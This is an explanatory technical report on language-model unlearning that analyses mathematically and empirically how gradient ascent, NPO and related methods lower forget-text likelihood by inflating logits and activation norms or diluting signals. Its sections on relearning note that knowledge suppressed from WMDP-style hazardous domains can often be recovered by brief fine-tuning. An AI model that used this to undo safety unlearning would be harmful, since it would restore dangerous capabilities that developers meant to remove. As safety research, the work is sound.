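# Lowering Forget-Text Likelihood by Inflating Logits and Activation Norms in Language Model Unlearning

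## How activations become probabilities, and what unlearning changes

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, or the knowledge learned from it, from a trained model without building a new one. Developers want to do this in large language models, which are neural networks that predict text piece by piece, because of privacy laws that grant a right to erasure, copyright disputes, and the worry that a model could help someone make a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data would remove its influence, but this is too expensive for a large model. Developers therefore fine-tune the existing model, which means training it briefly with a new objective, and often judge the result by how much probability the model still gives to the unwanted text. The model computes that probability from its weights, internal vectors and scores, so it can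 drop either because the knowledge is gone or because these quantities have changed size while most of what the model stored is still there.

### From a token to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer's computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

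A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

Nothing overwrites the stream. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its opposite.

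The MLP's output is a sum, $\sum_u n_u w_u$. The vectors $w_u$ are weights, which are the same for every text. The numbers $n_u$, called the MLP coefficients, are the activations of the MLP's neurons on the given text. Ferrando and colleagues report an interpretation of the MLP as a memory: each neuron responds to some pattern in its input, and when the pattern occurs, the neuron's stored vector $w_u$ is added to the stream, scaled by $n_u$. An MLP can thus produce a longer output vector through longer stored vectors or larger coefficients.

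Modern transformers normalise the stream before it enters each block. The original method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Llama 2 and many others use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both methods, the division gives the vector a length of $\sqrt d$, so stream vectors of length 10 and 1,000 that point the same way give the next block the same input. Adding a component in a new direction, however, shrinks the original content's share of the normalised vector, which is called dilution. For example, if a perpendicular vector of length 100 is added to a vector of length 10, the original content enters the next block at about a tenth of the size it would otherwise have had.

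After the last layer $L$ comes one more normalisation, and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The final step, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

The product inside the brackets is a list of raw scores called logits, one per token. Softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities by $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The negative log-likelihood of token $i$ is $-\log p_i$, and ordinary training lowers its average over the training text.

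Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-token vocabulary into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the negative log-likelihood of the third token is about 2.4. Adding 10 to all three logits does not change the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits, because the factor $e^{10}$ cancels between numerator and denominator. Tripling the logits keeps their order but cuts the third token's probability to about 0.002.

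Ordinary models adjust their logits through the length of the residual stream, even without unlearning. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a group of last-layer neurons with unusually large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons add vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. The extra length still makes the final normalisation divide by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together, so the model becomes less confident while its ranking of tokens barely changes. To test this, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its divisor frozen. In GPT-2 Small, the two versions gave about the same change in loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the gap was large for six of the large-weight neurons.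 A longer residual stream can therefore mean smaller logits, so the two need to be measured separately.

### What unlearning asks for

The forget set contains the texts whose influence developers want to remove, and the retain set contains those on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition of unlearning. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ be the distribution of models that the unlearning procedure produces, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ the distribution produced by training on the retain set alone. Both are distributions because training involves chance. Exact unlearning requires the two to be equal, while approximate unlearning requires some chosen distance between them to stay below a tolerance.

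The reference point for unlearning is a model retrained without the forget set, which still gives the forget text a nonzero probability. It can produce a plausible birthplace for an author whose biography it was never trained on, and sometimes the right one. An unlearned model that gives the forget text a far lower probability than the retrained model does has lowered it too far.

Unlearning research often uses four training objectives. Gradient ascent (GA) changes the weights to raise the usual prediction loss on the forget set. The updates from a forget example do not weaken after the model stops predicting it. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) blame this for a collapse in which the model loses all general usefulness and outputs gibberish.

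Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set by minimising $-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *TOFU* that methods using retain data outperformed those without it.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the gradient for each forget example by $2\pi^\beta/(\pi^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$, where $\pi$ is the example's probability under the current model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a hyperparameter. This weight starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the example becomes unlikely.

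On forget texts, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the residual stream at one chosen layer toward a fixed random vector of length $c$, the steering coefficient (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*). On retain texts, it keeps the stream close to the original model's.

In the first three methods, any growth in logits or activation norms is a by-product of lowering a probability, whereas RMU trains activations toward a set length. RMU is still a standard comparison. *DETER* (November 2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, uses it as the baseline for unlearning after training.

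### The benchmarks

Researchers who work on dangerous knowledge mostly use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit, and chance accuracy is 25%. Researchers usually also test on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge with the same chance level. Unlearning should lower WMDP accuracy without changing MMLU accuracy. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters often used in this work, scores 65.5% on the biology questions, 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU. Li and colleagues use biology papers and GitHub documents on related topics as forget texts, not the questions themselves, so the effect has to carry over from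 running text to exam questions.

WMDP accuracy depends only on which of four logits is largest, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number would not change it, although it would change the likelihood of a passage of text. There is also no retrained model to compare against, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability rather than the deletion of data.

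TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has a reference model that was never trained on the forget data. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, models can learn the facts only from the fine-tuning data. The reference model is fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

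Forget quality, one of the benchmark's two scores, is based on the truth ratio of each forget question, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, after an adjustment for length. Maini and colleagues compare the distributions of these ratios for the unlearned model and the retain-only model with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative curves. The p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A high value is weaker evidence on the 1% task than on the 10% task, because the 1% task has only 40 questions, covering two authors, and differences are harder to detect in a small sample.

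Model utility combines three measures: answer probability, overlap between the generated and correct answers (ROUGE), and truth ratio. Each is computed on three sets of questions, about the retain authors, real authors and world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one result near zero makes the whole score low. In the first tests, none of the four baseline methods, including GA and GradDiff, achieved a forget quality above 0.05 on the 1% task. On larger forget sets, the models with high forget quality had become useless.

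Forget quality penalises overshooting, unlike raw likelihood. Under gradient ascent (GA), it rises as the model approaches the retain-only model, then falls steeply as the model moves past that point. TOFU is still widely used, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes, but Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that lose this safeguard because they drop the retrained reference and check only whether the model fails to reproduce the answer.

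### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can remove knowledge from the weights, or suppress it by leaving it there but stopping it from reaching the output. Both lower the likelihood of the forget text. Because that likelihood depends on the network only through its final logits, a small change near the output can lower it as much as a large change throughout the network. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) use a first-order expansion to show that a slight shift in the last layers' weights can produce a big drop in log-probability while the features in earlier layers stay the same.

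Two runs by Xu and colleagues show the problem. They used GA to process 100 successive forget requests on Yi-6B, an open model, at several learning rates (the size of each training step). Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1% at a low rate, and to 0 at a rate six times as high. By that measure both models had forgotten the texts, but when they briefly fine-tuned each model on those texts, the first recovered to 80.0% and the second reached only 2.1%.

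Accuracy on the retain set had also collapsed, from 65.5% to 6.2%, but this fine-tuning brought it back to 65.0% in the first model without using any retain texts. Relearning is a poor explanation for that recovery, so the ability must have been there all along. The second model's retain accuracy stayed near 2%, which means the model was broken rather than cleanly unlearned. Before any recovery attempt, the two models could be told apart by the average drift of their activations, which was about 12 in the first and 133 in the second on a scale built from the original model's main directions of variation.

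Lasting, targeted removal seems to be rare. Xu and colleagues found one candidate, GradDiff restricted to the most influential weights, which lowered forget accuracy to 27.8%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. This test was easier to pass because the recovery didn't use the forget texts. In their main experiments, even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

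Researchers classify the common unlearning methods differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey, counts GA among the methods intended for removal because it changes the model's parameters. Yoon and colleagues class GA and NPO as suppressing output likelihood, and RMU as obfuscating internal representations. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, below a level where the knowledge is weakened but not gone. Much of the disagreement comes from whether methods are classified by their aim or by their effect.

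The evidence suggests that unlearning tends to suppress knowledge rather than delete it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate methods leave recoverable information in the middle layers even when output scores suggest that unlearning succeeded. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes one mechanism, in which some neurons learn during unlearning to stop the model from expressing the target knowledge without erasing it.

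### Quantities to measure

If likelihood cannot distinguish the cases, the magnitudes of the values a model computes between token and probability may help. Five of these are easy to compute.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | Euclidean length of the residual stream at one layer and one token | Where in the network, and on which tokens, the stream is long |
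| Norm ratio | That length divided by the original model's, same text, layer and token | Growth that unlearning caused |
| Centred logit range | Subtract the mean logit from every logit, then take highest minus lowest | Spread of the scores, free of any common shift |
| MLP coefficients | The neuron activations $n_u$ in a chosen layer | Whether stored vectors enter the stream with larger multipliers |
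| Weight-update norm | Length of the difference between the weights after and before unlearning | How far training moved the model |

The ratio is easier to interpret than the raw activation norm, which varies across layers and tokens in any model. A norm also doesn't measure direction, so Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, plotted the norm at each layer alongside the cosine similarity between the original and unlearned models' activations, measuring both at the last token of the prompt.

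For a single forget token, the useful number is the logit gap, which is the highest logit among all other tokens minus the forget token's logit. The gap is negative while the model still ranks the forget token first.

The weight-update norm matters most for the loss-based methods. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that gradient ascent on the usual loss can make feed-forward weights and gradients grow uncontrollably. A large update alone is ambiguous, though, because removing knowledge would also require changing the weights.

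## What the mathematics says about scale and likelihood

Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO set no target for the size of logits, activations or weights, so any growth they cause must come from the link between size and probability. That link depends on where the growth happens and which token the model already ranks first.

### Multiplying every logit

Suppose all the logits at one position grow by the same factor $s$, which leaves their order as it was. If $y$ is the next token of the forget text, its loss becomes

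$$L(s) = \log \sum_j e^{s z_j} - s z_y .$$

Differentiating the first term gives the average of the logits, each weighted by the probability that the rescaled model gives its token. With $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ for this average,

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \mathbb{E}_p[z] - z_y .$$

Scaling up the logits therefore makes the forget token less likely only if its logit is below the weighted average, and more likely if it is above. The table gives the probability of the first of three tokens for two sets of logits.

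| Logits | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.402 | 0.867 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | almost 1 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0.332 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

The forget token in the upper row behaves like a memorised one. Its logit of 5 is above the weighted average of 4.70, so scaling the logits lowers its probability only if they shrink. This effect is limited, because at $s = 0$ every token is equally likely and the loss is $\log V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, that is 10.4 nats (using the natural logarithm). In the lower row, another token already has a higher logit than the forget token, whose logit of 2 is below the average of 2.58. Scaling up the logits can therefore bring the forget token's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

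Differentiating a second time gives the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in $s$, so once increasing $s$ starts to raise the loss, further increases keep raising it. The weighted average also climbs toward the top logit as $s$ increases, so it eventually exceeds every other logit. A close runner-up may become slightly more likely first. With logits (2.9, 3, 1), the first token becomes slightly more likely until $s$ reaches about 1.5, and less likely after that.

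Uniformly rescaling the logits is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, the number by which a user can divide the logits before softmax. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) describes the norm of the logits as an inverse temperature. A model changed only in this way would therefore be the original model at another temperature. It would still produce the forget text whenever the user asked for the top-ranked token at each step, and the right temperature setting would restore the old probabilities exactly.

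Inflation alone cannot hide memorised text, so training has to change the token ranking at some point. After that, inflation multiplies the wrong token's lead. A logit lead of 0.1 leaves two tokens almost equally likely, but multiplying it by 100 makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten highest logits for the first answer token on WMDP's biology questions. After gradient-ascent-type unlearning, a few tokens had very large logits, larger than those in the original model or an RMU model. These tokens were often rare or irrelevant to the question. Rescaling alone would have kept the original model's top tokens, so unlearning had changed the ranking of tokens as well as enlarged the logits.

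### The gap that a given loss requires

The argument also runs backwards, from a measured loss to the logits that must lie behind it. Let $m$ be the forget token's logit gap. Dividing the softmax formula through by $e^{z_y}$ gives

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big).$$

The sum has $V-1$ terms, and the largest is $e^m$. Hence

$$\log(1 + e^m) \;\le\; L \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (V-1)e^m\big).$$

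Now take a loss of at least $\log V$. The gap cannot be negative, because the right-hand side would then fall below $\log V$. With $m \ge 0$, the 1 inside the right-hand logarithm is no larger than $e^m$, so the whole expression is at most $\log(V e^m) = m + \log V$. Rearranged,

$$m \;\ge\; L - \log V .$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a loss of 15 nats on one token requires a gap of at least 4.6 between the largest logit and that token's logit, and a loss of 50 nats requires a gap of 39.6 to 50. At least one of the two logits must then be half the gap or more in absolute value, so if the loss grows without limit, the logits must too. Large logits don't imply a high loss, however, since a model that confidently predicts the right token also has large logits and its loss is close to zero.

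When the loss is below $\log V$, the inequality requires no gap, because a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of exactly $\log V$ with no gap. A model that had never seen a passage of ordinary English would still predict it much better than random guessing would. An average loss above $\log V$ (10.4 nats per token) therefore means that the unlearned model ranks the true tokens below their competitors, often far below, which would not happen if it had never seen the passage.

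Some objectives avoid that region by design. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the model's predictions on forget text, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, but only up to a fraction $\tau$ of the maximum. Its forget loss can never exceed $\tau \log V$, whereas gradient ascent can raise the ordinary loss without limit.

### Why gradient ascent keeps pushing

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 at the forget token's position and 0 elsewhere. Gradient ascent moves the logits in this direction, which lowers the forget token's logit and raises each competitor's in proportion to its probability. When the model has memorised the token almost perfectly, $p$ is almost equal to $e_y$, so the gradient is almost zero. The gradient grows as the token becomes less likely. Once $p_y$ is near zero, its length lies between 1 and $\sqrt 2$ and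 stays in that range however long training continues.

In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the prediction becomes correct, but when training lowers the likelihood of the correct class, the gradient does not shrink as the prediction becomes wrong. Zhang and colleagues show this with a linear classifier. Once the classifier gives the correct class almost no probability, the gradient for that class's weights is approximately the input vector, so each further step moves the weights by about the same amount.

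*Stable Forgetting* turns this into three results about a plain multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a fixed nonlinearity. The activations entering the last of $K$ layers are $a_{K-1}$, so the logits are $z = W_K a_{K-1}$. By Lemma 3.1, if the loss goes to infinity under gradient ascent, so does the length of $z$. The proof is the two-sided inequality above with a slightly looser constant.

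Theorem 3.1 asks where that length comes from. Since $\|z\| \le \|W_K\| \, \|a_{K-1}\|$, there are two cases:

- If the activations stay bounded, the last layer's weights must grow without limit.
- If the activations do not stay bounded, the gradient of the last layer's weights must become arbitrarily large at some steps. That gradient is the product of the column vector $p - e_y$ and the row vector $a_{K-1}^\top$, so its size is the product of their lengths, and the first length stays away from zero.

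*Stable Forgetting* derives the lower bound on $p - e_y$ by assuming that one competitor gets all the probability. The result doesn't need this assumption, because the forget token's own coordinate has magnitude $1 - p_y$ even if the probability spreads over thousands of competitors.

Theorem B.1 extends the growth to earlier layers. Backpropagation computes the gradient at layer $k$ by multiplying $p - e_y$ by the transposed weight matrices of all the later layers, including $W_K^\top$. If $W_K$ diverges, every earlier gradient contains a diverging factor. The theorem assumes that the last activations are bounded, that $p - e_y$ keeps a fixed share of its length in the direction that $W_K^\top$ stretches most, and that the product of the matrices in between has a smallest singular value above zero at each step. (The smallest singular value is the least factor by which a matrix can stretch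 a vector.)

The last assumption is too weak for the conclusion because the smallest singular value can be positive at every step and still shrink toward zero. If it fell like $1/t$ while the last layer's weights grew like $t$, the lower bound on the gradient would stay constant instead of diverging. The proof also needs the activations entering layer $k$ not to vanish, which the theorem does not assume. The argument works if the smallest singular value and the norm of those activations both stay above a fixed positive constant. Otherwise, Theorem B.1 describes a way growth could spread backward but does not guarantee that it will.

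All three results assume that the loss goes to infinity, so they don't determine how large anything will be after the few hundred steps of a typical unlearning run. They also cover only pure ascent, while GradDiff adds a retain term that opposes it. *Stable Forgetting* reports growing weights and gradients in its own GradDiff runs, but this is a measurement that doesn't follow from the theorems.

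### NPO's fading push

If $D$ is the number of nats by which a forget example's log-likelihood has dropped since unlearning began, NPO's weight on that example works out as

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta D}} .$$

The weight NPO gives an example's gradient decays exponentially as $D$, the drop in the example's log-likelihood, grows. If gradient ascent would lower the log-likelihood by one nat per step, then under NPO with $\beta = 1$ the drop obeys $dD/dt = 2/(1+e^D)$, so $e^D + D - 1 = 2t$. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered the log-likelihood by 1,000 nats and NPO by 7.6. After a million steps, NPO has lowered it by 14.5 nats.

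Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for logistic regression, a linear model that sorts inputs into two classes. If the forget examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and no more numerous than the model's input dimensions, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Nobody has proved the same for a transformer, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on TOFU. The distance between the models' predictions on the forget set and those of the original model grew rapidly under gradient ascent and levelled off under NPO after several epochs.

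NPO's loss has the form $\log(1 + x)$, where $x$ is a power of the ratio of the forget text's current probability $\pi$ to its original probability. The loss can't go below zero and only approaches zero as $\pi$ does, so NPO still has no finite stopping point. Gu and colleagues argue that NPO inherits gradient ascent's unbounded loss, but they wrongly approximate the NPO loss by a multiple of $-\log \pi$ when $\pi$ is small.

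In theory, NPO diverges more slowly than gradient ascent, but this did not prevent collapse in the tested models. The NPO version of Zephyr-7B scored 43.7% on MMLU, against 58.5% for the original model and 42.6% for the GradDiff version, and NPO models gave the same extremely concentrated predictions as gradient-ascent models.

The mismatch may come from $\beta$ and the optimiser. At $\beta = 1$, a drop of 7.6 nats cuts the weight to 0.001, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.64, and Zhang and colleagues show that NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas their experiments use AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the whole gradient shrinks gradually, AdamW undoes much of the shrinkage. The fading weight then matters mainly because a retain term's gradient does not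 fade in the same way and comes to dominate the update.

A retain term can also stop unlearning early. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the logit gap, with its sign reversed, at the most uncertain token of each TOFU answer. They tested 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3 model, and in 41 of the 42 combinations the forget token ended up less suppressed than in a model trained without the forget data. They explain that with NPO and similar losses, the forget loss pushes a token down less as the token becomes unlikely, while the retain term keeps holding it up. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, which suppressed the token slightly more than the retain-only model did but lost its general usefulness. Gradient ascent alone overshot without limit, and utility collapsed within tens of steps.

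### What a final normalisation layer rules out

The perceptron in *Stable Forgetting* has nothing between its last activations and its output weights. A modern language model has a normalisation layer there, and this changes what growth can do. If $\hat x$ is the final residual stream rescaled to length $\sqrt d$, the logits are

$$z = W_U(\gamma \odot \hat x + b),$$

where $\gamma$, called the gain, and $b$ are the layer's learned scale and offset for each coordinate. RMSNorm usually omits $b$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of such a layer always lies on an ellipsoid, and for RMSNorm the gain alone determines that ellipsoid. Multiplying by $W_U$ gives another ellipsoid, so a model's possible logit vectors all satisfy one quadratic equation, which *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) writes out.

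This holds in real models. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss were from each model's ellipsoid. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that generated it, by several orders of magnitude, even when one of the alternatives was the preceding training checkpoint of the same model.

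The ellipsoid puts a ceiling on the loss. For RMSNorm, the gap between any competitor $j$ and the forget token is the dot product of $\hat x$ with the vector $\gamma \odot (w_j - w_y)$, where $w_j$ and $w_y$ are rows of the unembedding matrix. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$L \;\le\; \log V + \sqrt d \, \max_j \|\gamma \odot (w_j - w_y)\| .$$

Because of normalisation, the bound on the logit gap does not depend on the length of the residual stream. If training leaves $W_U$ and $\gamma$ unchanged, the loss has the same finite limit however large the hidden state grows, so the premise of Lemma 3.1 can never hold. That limit can still be very high. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a weighted difference of length 1, the gap can reach 64, which gives the forget token a probability of about $10^{-28}$. A model can become useless long before the loss reaches this limit.

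*Stable Forgetting* uses normalisation to justify its assumption that activations stay bounded. In a transformer, that assumption leads to the first case of Theorem 3.1, in which the output weights diverge. Full fine-tuning can produce this because it updates every parameter, including the gain and the unembedding matrix. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, usually in the attention and MLP layers. With the unembedding matrix frozen and activations bounded, the loss cannot diverge, so the theorem's limit cannot explain growing MLP weights in these runs.

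Several kinds of growth can still matter, the most direct being growth in the gain $\gamma$. In a model without the offset $b$, doubling every entry of $\gamma$ doubles every logit, so the scaling derivative applies exactly as written. Larger unembedding weights have the same effect.

A model can also change the scale of its logits with those weights frozen, because the unembedding matrix amplifies some directions more than others. Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of its 768 input directions to nearly zero. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), directions of this kind hold a substantial part of the residual stream's length. Training can enlarge the logits by moving length from these directions into ones that the matrix amplifies, or shrink them by doing the reverse, while the length of the normalised vector stays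 at $\sqrt d$.

Lengthening the stream in the middle of the network also affects the prediction, even if the stream's direction doesn't change. The next block receives the same normalised input and writes an output of the same size, but adds it to a longer stream. If the stream has length 10 halfway through and the remaining layers add a perpendicular vector of length 10, their contribution has length 0.71 after the final stream is normalised to length 1. If the stream had already grown to 100, their contribution would have length 0.10, and the later layers would have little effect on the prediction.

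Preference optimisation, the family of training methods from which NPO comes, can make a model's output collapse onto a small part of the vocabulary. *ECHO* (2026) tested whether the overall size of the outputs or their direction causes this collapse. One possible cause was an upward drift of all the logits, so *ECHO* penalised $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which measures their overall level. The collapse still happened, even though the penalty's gradient reached 19% to 43% of the size of the main training gradient.

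The better predictor was the set of logits produced by multiplying the unembedding matrix by an offset that the hidden states had come to share. In seven runs on Llama-2-7B, the offset's length stayed between 70 and 85 without any penalty, while its largest effect on a single token's logit climbed to 66. Under one of the penalties, the offset's length grew to 116, but its largest effect on a logit stayed below 5. Ranking these runs by hidden length alone would have reversed their order.

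### Dilution

Training can dilute a signal without changing the output weights. If the residual stream carries a signal of length 2 and training adds a perpendicular vector of length 6.5, the sum has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 6.5^2} = 6.80$. After normalisation, the signal accounts for $2/6.80 = 0.29$ of the length, down from all of it. In general, adding a perpendicular vector $r$ times as long as the signal reduces the signal's share to $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$.

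The effect on the forget token depends on the added vector's direction. If the vector appears just before the last normalisation and lies in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores, all the logits shrink to 0.29 of their former size. With the logits (5, 3, 1) from the first example, the top token's probability falls from 0.867 to 0.54. Its rank does not change, and shrinking the logits this way can never raise its loss above $\log V$.

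If the added vector has logits of its own, the order can change. Suppose it contributes 2 to the second token and nothing to the others. The totals become about (1.47, 2.88, 0.29), so the second token now has the highest logit and the first token's probability falls to 0.18. The first token's signal is still present, but it is weaker, and the second token's added logit outweighs it. From this point, any increase in the gain or the unembedding weights would lower the forget token's likelihood further.

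In the middle of the network, dilution does more than rescale the signal, because MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to the normalised stream. A neuron that fires above an input of 0.5, and used to receive 1.0 from the signal, now receives 0.29 and doesn't fire or add its stored vector to the stream. Dilution can reduce an attention score twice, because the score is a product of one vector computed at the current position and another computed at an earlier one. If both positions carry the added vector, the part of the score that comes from the two signals falls to $0.29^2$, or about 0.09 of its old value. The model can therefore lose access to what these weights store even if the weights don't change.

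The toy case assumes that the added vector is perpendicular to everything already in the stream. Real vectors may not be, so adding one can either lengthen or shorten the stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports a test of one of the neurons that lower a model's confidence by lengthening the stream. Raising its activation usually made predictions less confident but sometimes made them more confident, possibly because the stream already contained a component pointing the opposite way, so the addition shortened it.

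Dilution can be reversed, unlike the erasure of a stored fact. The longer stream still contains the original signal at its full length of 2, and subtracting the added vector before the next normalisation brings the signal's share back from 0.29 to 1. The subtraction has to happen before later blocks read the stream, because otherwise they compute their outputs from the weakened signal. RMU deliberately creates conditions close to this toy case.

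## Training runs that measure or prevent growth under gradient ascent

The divergence theorems describe a loss that goes to infinity, which no training run reaches, so only measurement can show how much logits and activation norms grow in real models. This growth might cause the decline in general ability that often follows gradient ascent. It might also explain why unlearning is shallow, meaning that brief fine-tuning restores the knowledge. The two claims need separate evidence, because growth can occur without a decline in ability, and a model may relearn easily even if its logits and norms never grew.

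### How much grows, and where

*Stable Forgetting* contains the most detailed measurements of weights and gradients. Its main experiment starts from Phi-1.5, a small open model, after it has learned the TOFU authors, and applies GradDiff for 1,000 steps to make it forget 10% of them. Training changes only rank-4 LoRA adapters, which are matrices of the form $AB^\top$ where $A$ and $B$ have four columns each, so the trainable parameters amount to 1.6% of the model's parameters.

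The gradient's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) climbed to about 100,000 with both ordinary LoRA and FILA, a variant that sets the adapters' starting values according to how much each weight matters for the forget data. The adapter weights kept growing in both runs, and the logits drifted with a large variance.

Most of the growth happened in the MLP layers, especially the deeper ones. The norm of the MLP components ended at 280 times its starting value with ordinary LoRA and 245 times with FILA. The gradient for the attention weights rose about 57-fold, from 15 to 850.

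To prevent this growth, *Stable Forgetting* replaces $AB^\top$ in the MLP adapters with $\phi(AB^\top)$, where $\phi$ is a bounded function applied to each entry. The preferred function is $\sin(\omega AB^\top)$ with $\omega = 100$, and tanh is an alternative. Both keep every entry between −1 and 1. With the sine, the gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100, the weight updates levelled off after about 300 steps, and the logits stayed centred near zero. With tanh, the gradient norm settled between 1,000 and 10,000. ReLU, which has no upper limit, gave the least stable run.

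Yin and colleagues instead measured the model's output, using the average logit gap at the most uncertain token of each forget answer. They ran gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had already undergone unlearning with another method. By the end, the average gap was about 75, compared with 4 in the retain-only model. A gap of 75 requires at least one of the two logits to be 37 or more in absolute value, so this is direct evidence of large logits under pure ascent. In a logged run of the same kind, the loss on the retain set reached the hundreds within roughly ten steps.

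GradDiff stopped much earlier in their experiments:

| Llama 3 model | Logit gap after GradDiff | Logit gap of the retain-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 3B | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 8B | 5.4 | 4.9 |

GradDiff's push on a forget token does not weaken, so Yin and colleagues attribute the stopping point to the retain term. About 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so protecting the retain set also limits how far the likelihood of many forget tokens falls. They assume, but don't prove, that GradDiff reaches this balance. The balance failed in the 8B run, where the model's answers about real authors and world facts overlapped with the correct ones by 9% or less.

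One study may have found a gap of about 2 while the other found gradients of 100,000 because they trained different models in different ways, and because averaging hides extreme cases. Across the 42 combinations of method and model size that Yin and colleagues tested, the least likely forget token had a probability between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-32}$. A probability of $10^{-32}$ is a loss of 74 nats. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so $\log V$ is 11.8 and that loss requires a logit gap of at least 62. Logits can therefore become very large on a few tokens while the typical gap remains small.

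### Growth and the loss of general ability

The bounded adapters in *Stable Forgetting* limited growth and also preserved general ability. The table shows the paper's scores for forgetting 10% of the authors with Phi-1.5, with ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answers in the last two columns.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
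| Retain-only | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| GradDiff, ordinary LoRA | 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| GradDiff, FILA | 2.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GradDiff, tanh | 0.342 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
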